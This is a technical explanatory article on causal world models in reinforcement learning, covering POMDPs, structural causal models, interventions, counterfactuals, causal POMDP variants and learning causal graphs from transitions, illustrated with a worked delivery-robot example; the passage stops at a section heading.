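# Causal world models for reinforcement learning and planning: structural causal models and causal POMDPs for explainable decisions

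## Decision processes, causal models and a worked example

A causal world model is a computer model of an environment that represents the things that matter as variables and gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes. An agent (a robot or program that chooses actions) can use it to predict what an action would do. The agent can also use it to work out what would have happened under a different action, which helps it explain its choices.

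Causal world models draw on three older lines of work. Operations researchers, and later computer scientists, worked out how to plan when actions have uncertain results and the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and others developed a mathematics of cause and effect. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, began to train neural networks that imitate an environment well enough for an agent to practise inside them.

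A small imaginary case makes the definitions easier to hold on to. A delivery robot has to take a parcel to the end of a corridor. The floor is wet on 30% of trips, and the robot has no sensor for water. It can drive fast or slowly, and all that counts is whether it arrives on time. The chance of that depends on both the speed and the floor:

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.1 |
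| Slow | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Before the robot drove itself, human operators steered it and could see whether the floor was wet. They drove fast on 80% of the dry trips and 10% of the wet ones. The robot now has to pick a speed without that information.

### Planning with and without a view of the state

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. Under the Markov assumption, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so also knowing the earlier history would not change any of the probabilities.

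A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The value obeys an equation that refers to itself:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), summing over every possible next state s′.

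In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. There is one such equation per state, and solving them together gives the values. In each state, the best policy picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest when V holds the best achievable values. One way to find this policy is value iteration, which starts with V at zero in every state. It computes the largest right-hand side over all actions for each state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats until the values barely change.

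The corridor robot cannot use a policy of that kind, because it does not know which state it is in. Its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces back to Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

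The agent acts on its belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. For the corridor robot, this is 0.3 on wet and 0.7 on dry. The robot needs the full distribution because acting only on the most likely state, though simpler, would mean treating the floor as dry and ignoring the 0.3 probability that it is wet, in which case driving fast nearly always fails.

When an agent with belief b takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

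b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summing over every previous state s.

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares whose third square is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other squares look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into an end wall leaves the robot where it was. The robot starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. This rules out square 3 and leaves about 0.067 on square 1, 0.3 on square 2 and 0.3 on square 4. Dividing by their total of 0.667 gives 0.10,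 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east with still no goal in sight, the belief in square 4 rises to 0.74.

If computed correctly, the belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future, so planning can treat it as the state of a new MDP. The expected reward of an action under a belief is the average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, Σ b(s) R(s, a). The framework treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. Stopping to test the floor would be worthwhile if the better choice afterwards made up for the delay.

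### World models and imagined rollouts

Kaelbling and colleagues start from a complete and correct model of the environment. Such a model is usually unavailable, so the agent or its designers have to learn one from data. A world model predicts how the environment changes when the agent acts. *DreamTest* (2026), a work on testing trained agents, describes world models in a way that is typical of current usage. Given an initial state, the model predicts the observations and rewards that follow and when the episode ends, without contact with the real environment. A sequence of states and actions that the model generates this way is called an imagined rollout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines "simulated rollout" the same way.

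The current use of the term "world model" owes most to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent it describes had three parts. One network compressed each video frame of a game into a short list of numbers. A second network, which kept a memory between steps, took in that list and the agent's action and produced a probability distribution over the next list. A very small controller chose the actions. For a task in the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber fitted the two networks to 10,000 recorded episodes of random play. They then trained the controller entirely in a simulation generated by the second network. In the real game, the agent survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the design was old, since Schmidhuber had described controllers coupled to a learned model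 in 1990.

Dreamer, a later family of agents, also generates imagined rollouts in a compressed space. During training, one part of the model infers the hidden state partly from the current observation, while another part learns to predict that state without that observation. Only the second part runs during an imagined rollout, so the model can keep generating states under any sequence of actions without new observations.

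None of this makes a world model causal. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, point out that researchers now apply the label "world model" to simulators, next-observation predictors and the implicit knowledge in large generative models. A predictor gives what is likely to happen next, whereas a causal model specifies mechanisms, so its user can change one and work out the result. The two give different answers when the training data record somebody else's choices. A network that learned from the operators' trips, with no record of the floor, would predict how a fast trip turns out when an operator has chosen to drive fast, but the robot needs a prediction for driving fast regardless of the floor's condition.

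### Structural causal models and the do operator

Pearl's framework puts that difference into mathematics. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model, or SCM, by four components. Exogenous variables, U, take their values from outside the model and serve as its noise. Endogenous variables, V, get their values inside it. A probability distribution P(U) covers the noise. Finally, each endogenous variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes, which the literature calls its parents, and its own noise terms:

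v := f(parents of v, u)

The sign := means that the right side determines the left. Unlike an ordinary equation, this one can't be rearranged, because that would turn an effect into a cause. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, and once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable.

The causal graph summarizes the model by showing which variables depend on which, without the exact functions. It has a node for each endogenous variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A appears in the function for B. A two-headed arrow connects two variables that share a source of noise. The graph's main content is in its missing arrows, each of which represents the claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

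An intervention, do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside. We compute its consequences by replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving the other functions and the noise distribution unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows out of it. The idea came from economics. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to Haavelmo in 1943, and Strotz and Wold wrote in 1960 of "wiping out" an equation. Pearl says he learned what the operation does to a graph from a lecture Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991.

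A game with two dice, also from Bareinboim and colleagues, illustrates the operation. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y the difference. An observer who sees that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is 0, because both dice must show 1. If someone instead announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, that is do(X = 2). The chance that the difference is 0 then stays at one in six, because the sum carries information about the difference but has no effect on it.

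The dice are a confounder of the two numbers. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes their correlation differ from the effect of one on the other. In the corridor, the floor confounds speed and arrival.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level, association or "seeing", concerns what observing X implies about Y, and the answer is an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x). For example, a shop can learn from its records alone that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next level, intervention or "doing", concerns what happens to Y if somebody sets X, written P(y | do(x)). The top level, counterfactuals or "imagining", concerns what Y would have been had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and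 Y was y′. This is written P(yₓ | x′, y′).

Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which the levels give very different answers. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and everyone else who takes it dies. Resistance usually goes together with high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom.

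- In the records, 74% of the treated patients survive and 32% of the untreated.
- If an official gave everyone the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody got it, 40% would.
- Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

Because the doctors chose well whom to treat, the drug looks excellent in the records even though it does harm on average. Untreated patients who died would almost always have died with the drug too. All three answers come from the same equations and the same noise.

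Collecting more records would not have turned the first answer into the second, because records describe what happened when people chose X for their own reasons, and those reasons may be related to Y. Pearl gives the example of a shop that is considering doubling a price. Its sales data may include earlier price rises made under particular market conditions, but customers may respond differently when the owner simply decides to raise the price.

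Controlled experiments remove that problem but still cannot answer third-level questions, since nobody can take a patient who had the drug and run the same illness again without it. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two small models. In both, one coin decides who gets a treatment and a second coin affects recovery. In the first model, a patient recovers if the second coin lands heads, treated or not. In the second, treated patients recover on heads and untreated patients recover on tails. Every possible experiment gives the same result in both models, with half the patients recovering in each group. But if a treated patient died, the first model implies that the patient would also have died without the treatment, while the second implies that the patient would have recovered.

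They also prove, in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that such gaps are normal. For almost every SCM, the facts at one level do not determine the facts at the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Exceptions exist, such as when Y simply copies X. Much of the field consists of methods for drawing causal conclusions from observational data, which the theorem allows as long as the data are combined with some outside assumption. That assumption is very often a causal graph, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption.

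### The corridor as a structural causal model

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, brought SCMs and POMDPs together for reinforcement learning with a model. They show that any POMDP, together with a policy, has an equivalent SCM. The trick is to replace each conditional probability with a deterministic function and an independent noise term. An event with probability 0.3, for example, becomes "a random number between 0 and 1 came out below 0.3". The corridor needs three such numbers, u₁, u₂ and u₃, each uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others:

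- Floor := wet if u₁ < 0.3, otherwise dry
- Speed := fast if u₂ < q(Floor), otherwise slow, where q(dry) = 0.8 and q(wet) = 0.1
- On time := yes if u₃ < p(Speed, Floor), otherwise no, where p is the table of arrival chances

The graph has arrows from floor to speed, from floor to arrival and from speed to arrival. The second equation is the operators' policy. Putting a different driver in charge means replacing that equation and keeping the others. Buesing and colleagues treat any change of policy this way, as an intervention.

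For a robot that always drives fast, the second equation becomes "Speed := fast". The floor is still wet 30% of the time, so

P(on time | do(fast)) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

P(on time | do(slow)) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77

A robot that cannot see the floor should drive slowly. The operators' habits do not affect either number, because the intervention deleted the equation that contained them. They would strongly affect a comparison of fast and slow trips in the operators' logs, where nearly all the fast trips were on dry floors.

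The corridor example is fairly realistic. In *CAR-DESPOT*, Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023) list slippery surfaces among the hidden confounders that robots meet in practice. Their planning method also assumes two phases much like those in the corridor. The first is a site survey with people present and enough sensors to record the confounder. In the second, a robot works alone and cannot observe the confounder.

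An ordinary POMDP planner would reach the same two numbers. With a reward of 1 for arriving on time and a belief of 0.3 that the floor is wet, its expected reward is the same sum. The results agree because the table includes the floor and gives the true probability for each combination. Problems arise when the table is estimated from data and leaves out a relevant cause. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a stockroom whose staff make errors that affect both the day's order and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, when the stockroom is empty and no order is placed, the chance of a full stockroom the next day is 0.1. If an outside agent sets the order to zero when the stockroom is empty, the chance is 0.82. The SCM yields both figures. An MDP's transition table could hold either, and its format doesn't show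 whether the figure describes observation or intervention.

Kori and Russo state when a learned prediction for an action can be treated as the effect of do(action). Every action must have some chance of occurring in every state, an action must work the same way whoever chooses it, and no unmeasured cause may influence both the choice and the outcome once the state is known. The operators' logs meet the last condition if and only if they include the floor. We cannot tell from the logs whether another common cause is missing, such as a heavy parcel that made the operators slow down and also delayed the robot. In the corridor graph, an arrow joins every pair of variables. Pearl observes that a graph with this shape has no testable implications, so no amount of data on floor, speed and arrival could refute it.

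Even if the graph is right, one choice in the equations remains open. As written, u₃ stands for everything else about a trip that affects arrival, and it has the same value whichever speed the robot picks. A modeller could instead give fast and slow trips separate noise terms without changing the table or the values 0.66 and 0.77. This choice affects only answers to questions about trips that have already happened, such as whether a robot that drove fast and arrived late would have been on time had it driven slowly.

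## Writing an environment as a causal model

The corridor model has three variables and one choice of speed per trip. Most environments have more variables and run for many steps, so the modeler has more to decide. The main choices are what to treat as a variable, how long a time step lasts, and whether the agent's action has its own equation.

### Variables and time steps

A causal model represents causes and effects as relations between variables, so the modeller starts by factoring the state. This means writing each state as a list of values (v₁, …, vₙ), one per variable. An MDP doesn't require this step, because its states can have no inner structure.

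*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) illustrates this with the Vacuum world, a textbook environment in which a robot cleans two squares. The three state variables are the robot's position and whether each square is clean (clean₁ and clean₂). The robot can go Left, go Right or Suck, which cleans the square it is on. If it tries to move past the edge, it stays where it is and the environment returns the outcome "failure".

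Factoring makes the model much smaller. The Vacuum world has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states and 3 actions. If the results of actions were uncertain, a full transition table would need 7 free probabilities for each of the 24 combinations of state and action, or 168 in all. But the next value of clean₁ depends only on the action, the position and the current value of clean₁, which makes 12 combinations. The same goes for clean₂, and the next position depends only on the action and the current position, which makes 6. The factored model therefore needs only 30 probabilities. With ten squares in a row, it needs 870, while the full table needs about 315 million. This saving comes entirely from the arrows that the modeller leaves out of the graph, so it is justified only to the extent that leaving them out is justified.

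The right number of variables depends on the model's purpose and on the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with only four actions and nine variables, such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy buildings destroyed. Bareinboim and colleagues note that a robot's precise location may be an endogenous variable if the robot has good sensors and part of the noise if it doesn't. A variable moved into the noise still has effects. Without the floor variable, the corridor model's graph would need a two-headed arrow between speed and arrival, because the two would share a noise term in the operators' logs.

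When the environment changes over time, each variable needs a node for each step. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) uses such a graph, called a full time graph, for states, actions and rewards. Modellers rarely need to draw the whole graph. If the mechanisms stay the same and no direct effect skips a step, a two-time-step graph is enough. It contains the variables at time t, the variables at time t + 1, and arrows to each later variable from its direct causes. An effect that takes longer than one step needs an extra variable to carry the earlier value forward.

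The modeller also has to decide whether variables at t + 1 may influence each other. Yu and colleagues assume that the next variables are independent of one another given the current state and action, which makes the graph much easier to learn from data. This is reasonable when steps are short. But if the corridor robot moves in ten-second steps, its wheels may slip during a step and affect where it ends up in that same step. Slipping and final position then remain correlated even when we know the speed and the floor at the start.

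*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) allows an arrow from slipping to position. It puts the variables in a fixed order and lets same-step arrows run only from variables earlier in that order to later ones, which rules out loops. When two crates lean against each other, no such order exists because each holds the other up. The modeller must then treat the pair as one variable or use steps short enough for each push to come before its effect.

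### One equation per variable, or one per action

Given the variables, the action can enter the model in two ways. It can be one more input to each equation, or each action can have its own set of equations. For the Vacuum world, with square 1 on the left, the rules translate as follows:

| Next value | One equation, with action a as an input | Under Left | Under Right | Under Suck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
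| position′ | 1 if a = Left, 2 if a = Right, otherwise position | 1 | 2 | position |
| clean₁′ | yes if a = Suck and position = 1, otherwise clean₁ | clean₁ | clean₁ | yes if position = 1, otherwise clean₁ |
| clean₂′ | yes if a = Suck and position = 2, otherwise clean₂ | clean₂ | clean₂ | yes if position = 2, otherwise clean₂ |
| failure | yes if a = Left and position = 1, or a = Right and position = 2 | yes if position = 1 | yes if position = 2 | no |

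The single-equation column is an SCM in which the action is an ordinary node, with arrows to all four variables. Yu and colleagues use the vocabulary a little differently from Pearl. They call the current state variables and the action exogenous because they are inputs to the model. Their equations also return a probability distribution, whereas Pearl's return a value computed from noise.

The other columns form an action influence model, which Madumal and colleagues introduced. It consists of exogenous variables U, endogenous variables V, a range of possible values for each variable, a set of actions, and structural equations. A variable X has a separate equation, F_{X.A}, for each action A that influences it, so every arrow in the graph is labeled with an action. The variables with no outgoing arrows are the reward variables. In the StarCraft model, for example, supply depots and barracks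 affect the number of army units only under the action "train offensive unit".

Yu and colleagues restate the definition so that every pair of action and variable has an equation, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 equations in the Vacuum world. The original definition gives only six, because sucking doesn't move the robot and moving doesn't clean anything.

Separate equations for each action are clearly better for explanations. In the single SCM, an arrow runs from position to clean₁′ whatever the robot does. The action influence model has that arrow only under Suck, so a reader can see that going Left leaves the dirt alone. However, we can fit each equation only to data from the steps on which the agent took that action, and an action with infinitely many values, such as a steering angle, would need infinitely many equations.

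Yu and colleagues avoid this by fitting one SCM and deriving the action influence model from it. Each parent in their equations has a weight that depends on the action, and they drop the parents whose weight falls below a threshold. In the Vacuum world, a well-fitted model should drop position from the equation for clean₁′ whenever the action is Left.

The two groups also handle time differently. Madumal and colleagues draw one node per variable, without time steps. In their graph, a path from building a supply depot to destroying enemy units passes through an arrow that belongs to another action, training units. The graph therefore summarizes which variables can affect which others over a long stretch of play. Yu and colleagues use a graph that covers a single step and chain copies of it to follow an action's later effects.

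### Influence diagrams

In an SCM, the agent's action also has an equation, which the modeller must replace whenever the agent's policy changes. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that standard models in reinforcement learning leave the action without an equation. Influence diagrams, which represent decision problems as graphs, also leave the action without an equation.

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people used them to make better choices. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* reviews the classic version, which has decision nodes, chance nodes and sometimes a utility node for the decision maker's preferences. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the variable's value when choosing. An arrow into a chance node represents only probabilistic dependence, and the paper concludes from an example that such a diagram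 can represent cause and effect inadequately.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which the arrows reflect the causal structure of the environment. A causal influence diagram is a graph without cycles and with three kinds of node: decision nodes, utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, and structure nodes for everything else. To make the diagram quantitative, the paper adds a finite set of values for each variable, independent noise terms, and a function for every node except the decisions, forming a structural causal influence model. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains that decisions have no function because they come from outside the model. A policy is the missing function, which computes the decision from whatever the agent observes, plus noise if the agent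 randomises. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary SCM.

In the corridor, speed becomes a decision node and arrival a utility node worth 1 or 0. The operators' diagram has an arrow from floor to speed and the robot's does not, so comparing them gives the value of seeing the floor. With the arrow, the best policy is to drive fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones, and the chance of arriving on time is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. Without it, the best policy is always to drive slowly, which gives 0.77, so a perfect water sensor would raise the robot's chance of arriving on time by 7 percentage points.

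For diagrams with one decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone shows whether an observation could have any value of this kind. In one of their examples, a program predicts university students' grades. Knowing a student's high school can help the program, but knowing their gender can't, because gender has no bearing on grades in that graph.

A diagram of an agent that acts repeatedly needs a decision node and a utility node at every step. Ceriscioli and Mohan use such a diagram with infinitely many steps and compress it to two. Its chance nodes have conditional probabilities instead of functions and noise, so the underlying model is a causal Bayesian network. Cannizzaro and Kunze note that such a network can be used to answer questions about interventions but not, by itself, counterfactual questions.

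### Three meanings of "causal POMDP"

"Causal POMDP" is the natural name for any of these models when some of the state is hidden. However, papers have used this name, or a similar one, for at least three different things.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, mean a POMDP with an extra hidden variable u that never changes and that influences both the current state s and the next state s′. They have physical scenes in mind, where u stands for things like the masses of objects, friction, or the direction and strength of gravity. No single moment reveals these quantities. The states are vectors of real numbers, and the intervention applies to the state, where most authors would apply it to the action. Li and colleagues want to predict how a scene would have unfolded if somebody had moved or removed an object. They contrast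 two predictions:

p(s′ | s, a) = ∫ p(s′ | u, s, a) p(u | s, a) du

p(s′ | do(s), a) = ∫ p(s′ | u, s, a) p(u) du

The formulas differ only in how they weight the possible values of u, because observing a state gives evidence about u and setting it does not. Suppose the corridor robot ends up skewed halfway along on 50% of wet trips and 5% of dry ones. Someone who sees it skewed should raise the probability of a wet floor from 0.3 to 0.81. An engineer who has just turned the robot by hand, and has no other evidence, should keep it at 0.3.

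For this to work, u has to account for every common cause of one state and the next. An ordinary POMDP could also include u as a constant part of the hidden state. Separating u from the state is mainly useful for questions about do(s), because the modeller can then change the scene without changing the physics.

Cannizzaro and Kunze define an SCM-POMDP, which is a POMDP written as an SCM. Its endogenous variables are the current state, the agent's action, the next state, the observation and the reward. They also define an SCM-UCPOMDP ("UC" stands for "unobserved confounding"), which adds hidden variables that influence both the agent's action and the next state. Their example is a robot crossing a grid in which one cell contains an electromagnet that interferes with its sensors.

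In the confounded version, Cannizzaro and Kunze distinguish reactive behaviour, where the hidden variables affect what the agent does, from deliberative behaviour, where the agent chooses independently of them. The transition probabilities are P(S′ | S, A) for reactive behaviour and P(S′ | S, do(A = a)) for deliberative behaviour. The operators' trips count as reactive if the logs don't record the floor. Unlike u in the model of Li and colleagues, the hidden variables may change from step to step. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the name "causal MDP" for a closely related model with hidden confounders.

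Ceriscioli and Mohan's causal POMDP is a factored POMDP. It consists of an ordered list of state variables, a finite set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function that depends on the action and some of the variables, a set of observable variables with their observation probabilities, and a discount factor. What makes it causal is that T splits into one mechanism per variable:

T(v, a, v′) = Π Tᵢ(vᵢ′ | a, parents of vᵢ′), multiplying over all the variables.

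A variable's parents can come from the previous time step or from earlier in the order at the same step. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that the modeller can always include the observable variables in the state, so a noisy camera reading, for example, becomes another state variable.

Splitting T into mechanisms lets the modeller change one and keep the rest. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a delivery rover whose world model comes from cities with temperate weather. If the rover moves to a place with less friction, the mechanisms that depend on friction change, but the one for visibility may not. An undivided transition table has no entry for friction that the modeller could change.

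The three definitions overlap. Ceriscioli and Mohan's version can represent a constant hidden cause, such as mass, as an unobserved state variable whose mechanism copies its value forward. It cannot represent a hidden cause of the agent's action, because the agent chooses its action based on what it observes. Modeling data from operators who reacted to something unrecorded requires Cannizzaro and Kunze's confounded version.

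### Turning any POMDP into an SCM

The corridor's SCM turned each chance event into a comparison with a random number. Buesing and colleagues give a general procedure for doing this, which proves that it works for every POMDP. The row of four squares from Kaelbling and colleagues is small enough to show every step of the procedure.

1. List the variables of an episode in order of time: the state, the observation, the action, the next state, and so on.
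2. For each variable, write down its probabilities given the variables before it. In a POMDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action. From square 2, a move east leads to square 1 with probability 0.1 and to square 3 with probability 0.9.
3. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments with these lengths, one for each possible value. Here, square 1 gets the segment from 0 to 0.1 and square 3 gets the rest.
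4. Draw a noise term u uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of all the others, and pick the value whose segment contains u. The equation for a move east from square 2 is then S′ := 1 if u < 0.1, otherwise 3.
5. Do the same for every other variable. The starting state, with one third each on squares 1, 2 and 4, needs three equal segments. The observation needs no noise, because the robot always recognises the goal. The equation for the action is the agent's policy.

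The finished SCM produces every episode with the same probability as the original POMDP. For continuous variables, the cumulative distribution function replaces the segments. It gives the probability that a variable is at most x, and its inverse turns u into a value of the variable.

The procedure treats the whole state as one variable, so it doesn't reveal which parts of the state influence which others. It also takes the transition probabilities as given. For the stockroom with the error-prone staff, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second SCM that gives the stock level a single independent noise term, as the procedure would. This model correctly predicts the effect of every order, but it wrongly predicts the same probabilities for the manager's records. Buesing and colleagues explicitly assume no further hidden confounders.

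The rewriting is also not unique. Besides choosing between shared and separate noise terms, the modeller can put the segments in any order. Wet trips in the corridor show how much freedom this leaves. We can sort them by what would happen at each speed:

| Noise for arrival on a wet floor | On time at both speeds | Only if fast | Only if slow | Late at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term for both speeds | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
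| Separate terms for fast and slow | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| One term, segments reversed for slow | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Every row gives the same arrival chances, 0.1 for fast trips and 0.7 for slow ones, so the rows differ only in their counterfactual answers. To choose between them, the modeller needs to know something about what the noise represents. For instance, if most delays come from people blocking the corridor, a single shared term is more plausible than the reversed version, in which the conditions that let a fast trip succeed make a slow one fail.

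### What each form assumes

All of these forms exclude cycles within a time step, but their other requirements differ. A modeller with continuous controls can't use an action influence model directly. If the graph is unknown, the modeller has to learn it or choose a form that needs only a coarse graph.

| Form | Finite actions | Known graph | Static hidden causes | No same-step cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
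| Single SCM of Yu and colleagues | Not required | Not required; learned from data | Not modelled | Assumed; no same-step arrows at all |
| Action influence model of Madumal and colleagues | Required | Required; drawn by hand | Not modelled | Assumed |
| Structural causal influence model of Everitt and colleagues | Required | Required | Allowed, as unobserved structure nodes | Assumed |
| Causal POMDP of Li and colleagues | Not required | Only the arrows between u, the state, the action and the observation | Required; u is constant | Assumed |
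| SCM-UCPOMDP of Cannizzaro and Kunze | Not part of the definition; their test has four moves | Required | Allowed; hidden causes may also vary and affect the action | Assumed |
| Causal POMDP of Ceriscioli and Mohan | Required | Required | Allowed, as unobserved state variables | Assumed; same-step arrows follow a fixed order |
| POMDP rewritten by Buesing and colleagues | Not required | Follows from the POMDP | Allowed, as part of the state | Assumed |

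## Finding the causal graph and fitting its equations

Most of these models need a causal graph before anyone can fit their equations. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from recorded transitions. In theory, an observer could also infer the graph from the choices of an agent that performs well even when its environment changes.

### Graphs drawn by experts

Madumal and colleagues draw their graphs by hand and learn only the equations. While the agent trains, they store the state, action, reward and next state of each transition. They then fit each variable's equation by regression on its parents.

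This approach needs few resources, and people can read the graph because a person drew it. However, regression can't add a missing arrow. Suppose an expert overlooks the arrow from floor to arrival in the corridor. Arrival then has speed as its only parent, and fitting its equation to the operators' logs gives a 0.86 chance of arriving on time when driving fast and 0.73 when driving slowly. The true chances when the robot sets the speed are 0.66 and 0.77, so it would pick the wrong speed however many trips the logs contained. An unnecessary arrow usually does less harm, because with enough varied data the regression can learn to give that parent almost no weight.

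Yu and colleagues object that this approach needs an expert to supply the structure in advance. They also consider the resulting models too inaccurate for training an agent.

### Testing each possible edge

Yu and colleagues infer the graph from transitions instead. The inputs are the current state variables and the action, and the outputs are the next state variables and any outcomes, such as a crash. They draw an edge from an input to an output if and only if the two are statistically dependent given all the other inputs. This means that knowing the input must improve the prediction of the output even when every other input is already known.

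To see why the other inputs matter, suppose the corridor's operators also switched on a warning light on 90% of wet trips and 10% of dry ones, and that the light affects nothing. With the light on, 69% of trips arrive on time, compared with 87% with it off. But among fast trips on dry floors, 90% arrive on time whether the light is on or off, and the light makes no difference for the other three combinations of speed and floor either. The rule therefore correctly gives no edge from light to arrival. If the logs left out the floor, the rule would wrongly add that edge, because 64% of fast trips arrive on time with the light on and 90% with it off.

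Such misleading correlations are common in reinforcement learning because state variables depend on the same earlier variables. Yu and colleagues point out that these correlations arise even when the agent acts at random.

In general, causal discovery is harder than this, because you can't tell from a correlation between two variables which one causes the other. Here the inputs come before the outputs, so any edge between them must run from input to output. Yu and colleagues also assume that the outputs are independent given the inputs, so the graph has only two layers, with no edges between outputs. Holding the other inputs fixed therefore blocks every indirect path from an input to an output, and any remaining dependence must come from a direct edge.

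The converse also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph and not a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly. Under these assumptions, Yu and colleagues prove that one test per pair identifies the parents of every output. They also prove that data from a different policy would give the same parents if faithfulness also holds for those data.

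With finite data, a test gives only a degree of evidence, and a threshold η sets how much evidence an edge needs. A smaller η gives a sparser graph. This is the direction first given in the paper's main text, but two sentences later a smaller η is associated with a denser and more accurate graph. "Denser" is a slip, because the proof in the appendix shows that the parents found with a smaller η are a subset of those found with a larger one. The proof also shows that predictions from the smaller set are at best equally accurate.

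The accuracy result assumes well-trained equations. With limited data, extra parents can make predictions worse. The chosen value of η ranged from 0.05 to 0.4 across the experiments.

### One graph for all actions

The discovered graph doesn't show which edges matter under each action. To find out without running a separate discovery for every action, Yu and colleagues fit one neural network per output variable and use its attention weights, which set how much each input counts:

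1. An encoder turns each parent into a vector of fixed length, and a linear map turns that vector into the parent's contribution.
2. A small recurrent network turns the action into a query vector q.
3. Each state variable i has a learned key vector kᵢ. Its weight is exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kⱼ · q)), summing over all the parents that are state variables. The action's own contribution gets the remaining weight.
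4. The network adds up the weighted contributions, and a decoder turns the sum into a probability distribution for the output.

Training maximises the probability the networks assign to the recorded outputs. After training, the keys are fixed and the query depends only on the action, so each action has its own set of weights. For each action, Yu and colleagues keep the parents whose weight exceeds a second threshold.

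A low weight is only indirect evidence that a parent doesn't matter, because a large contribution could make up for it. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the method on a small artificial environment with known equations. It has four actions and five variables:

- x₁ drifts upwards by about 1 per step.
- x₂ takes the value of x₁ under the first action and otherwise keeps its own value.
- x₃ grows by x₁ under the first action, by x₂ under the second, and by 5 or 10 under the other two.
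- x₄ is a weighted average of x₃ and its own previous value.
- A clock-like variable grows by 5, 10 or 20, depending on the action.

All of them except the clock also receive random noise. Because x₁ and the clock rise together, a network can easily learn a false causal link between them.

| Method | Accuracy in recovering the true dependencies |
|---|---|
| Discovered graph, then attention weights | 99.3% |
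| Separate discovery for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention weights alone, with every edge allowed | 90.0% |

The gap between 90% and 99.3% is bigger than it looks. With five inputs, five outputs and four actions, there are 100 possible dependencies between state variables, of which only 26 are real. If the accuracy figure counts all 100, a method that reported no dependencies would score 74%. However, this environment satisfies the method's assumptions by design, since the agent sees every relevant variable and the noise terms are independent.

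Attention alone can mistake a good predictor for a cause. In a StarCraft task with every edge allowed, the model gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of supply depots. Time predicted that number well because the agent always built more depots as the game went on. In the graph that Yu and colleagues discovered with independence tests, game time affects only its own next value.

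### Causal dynamics learning

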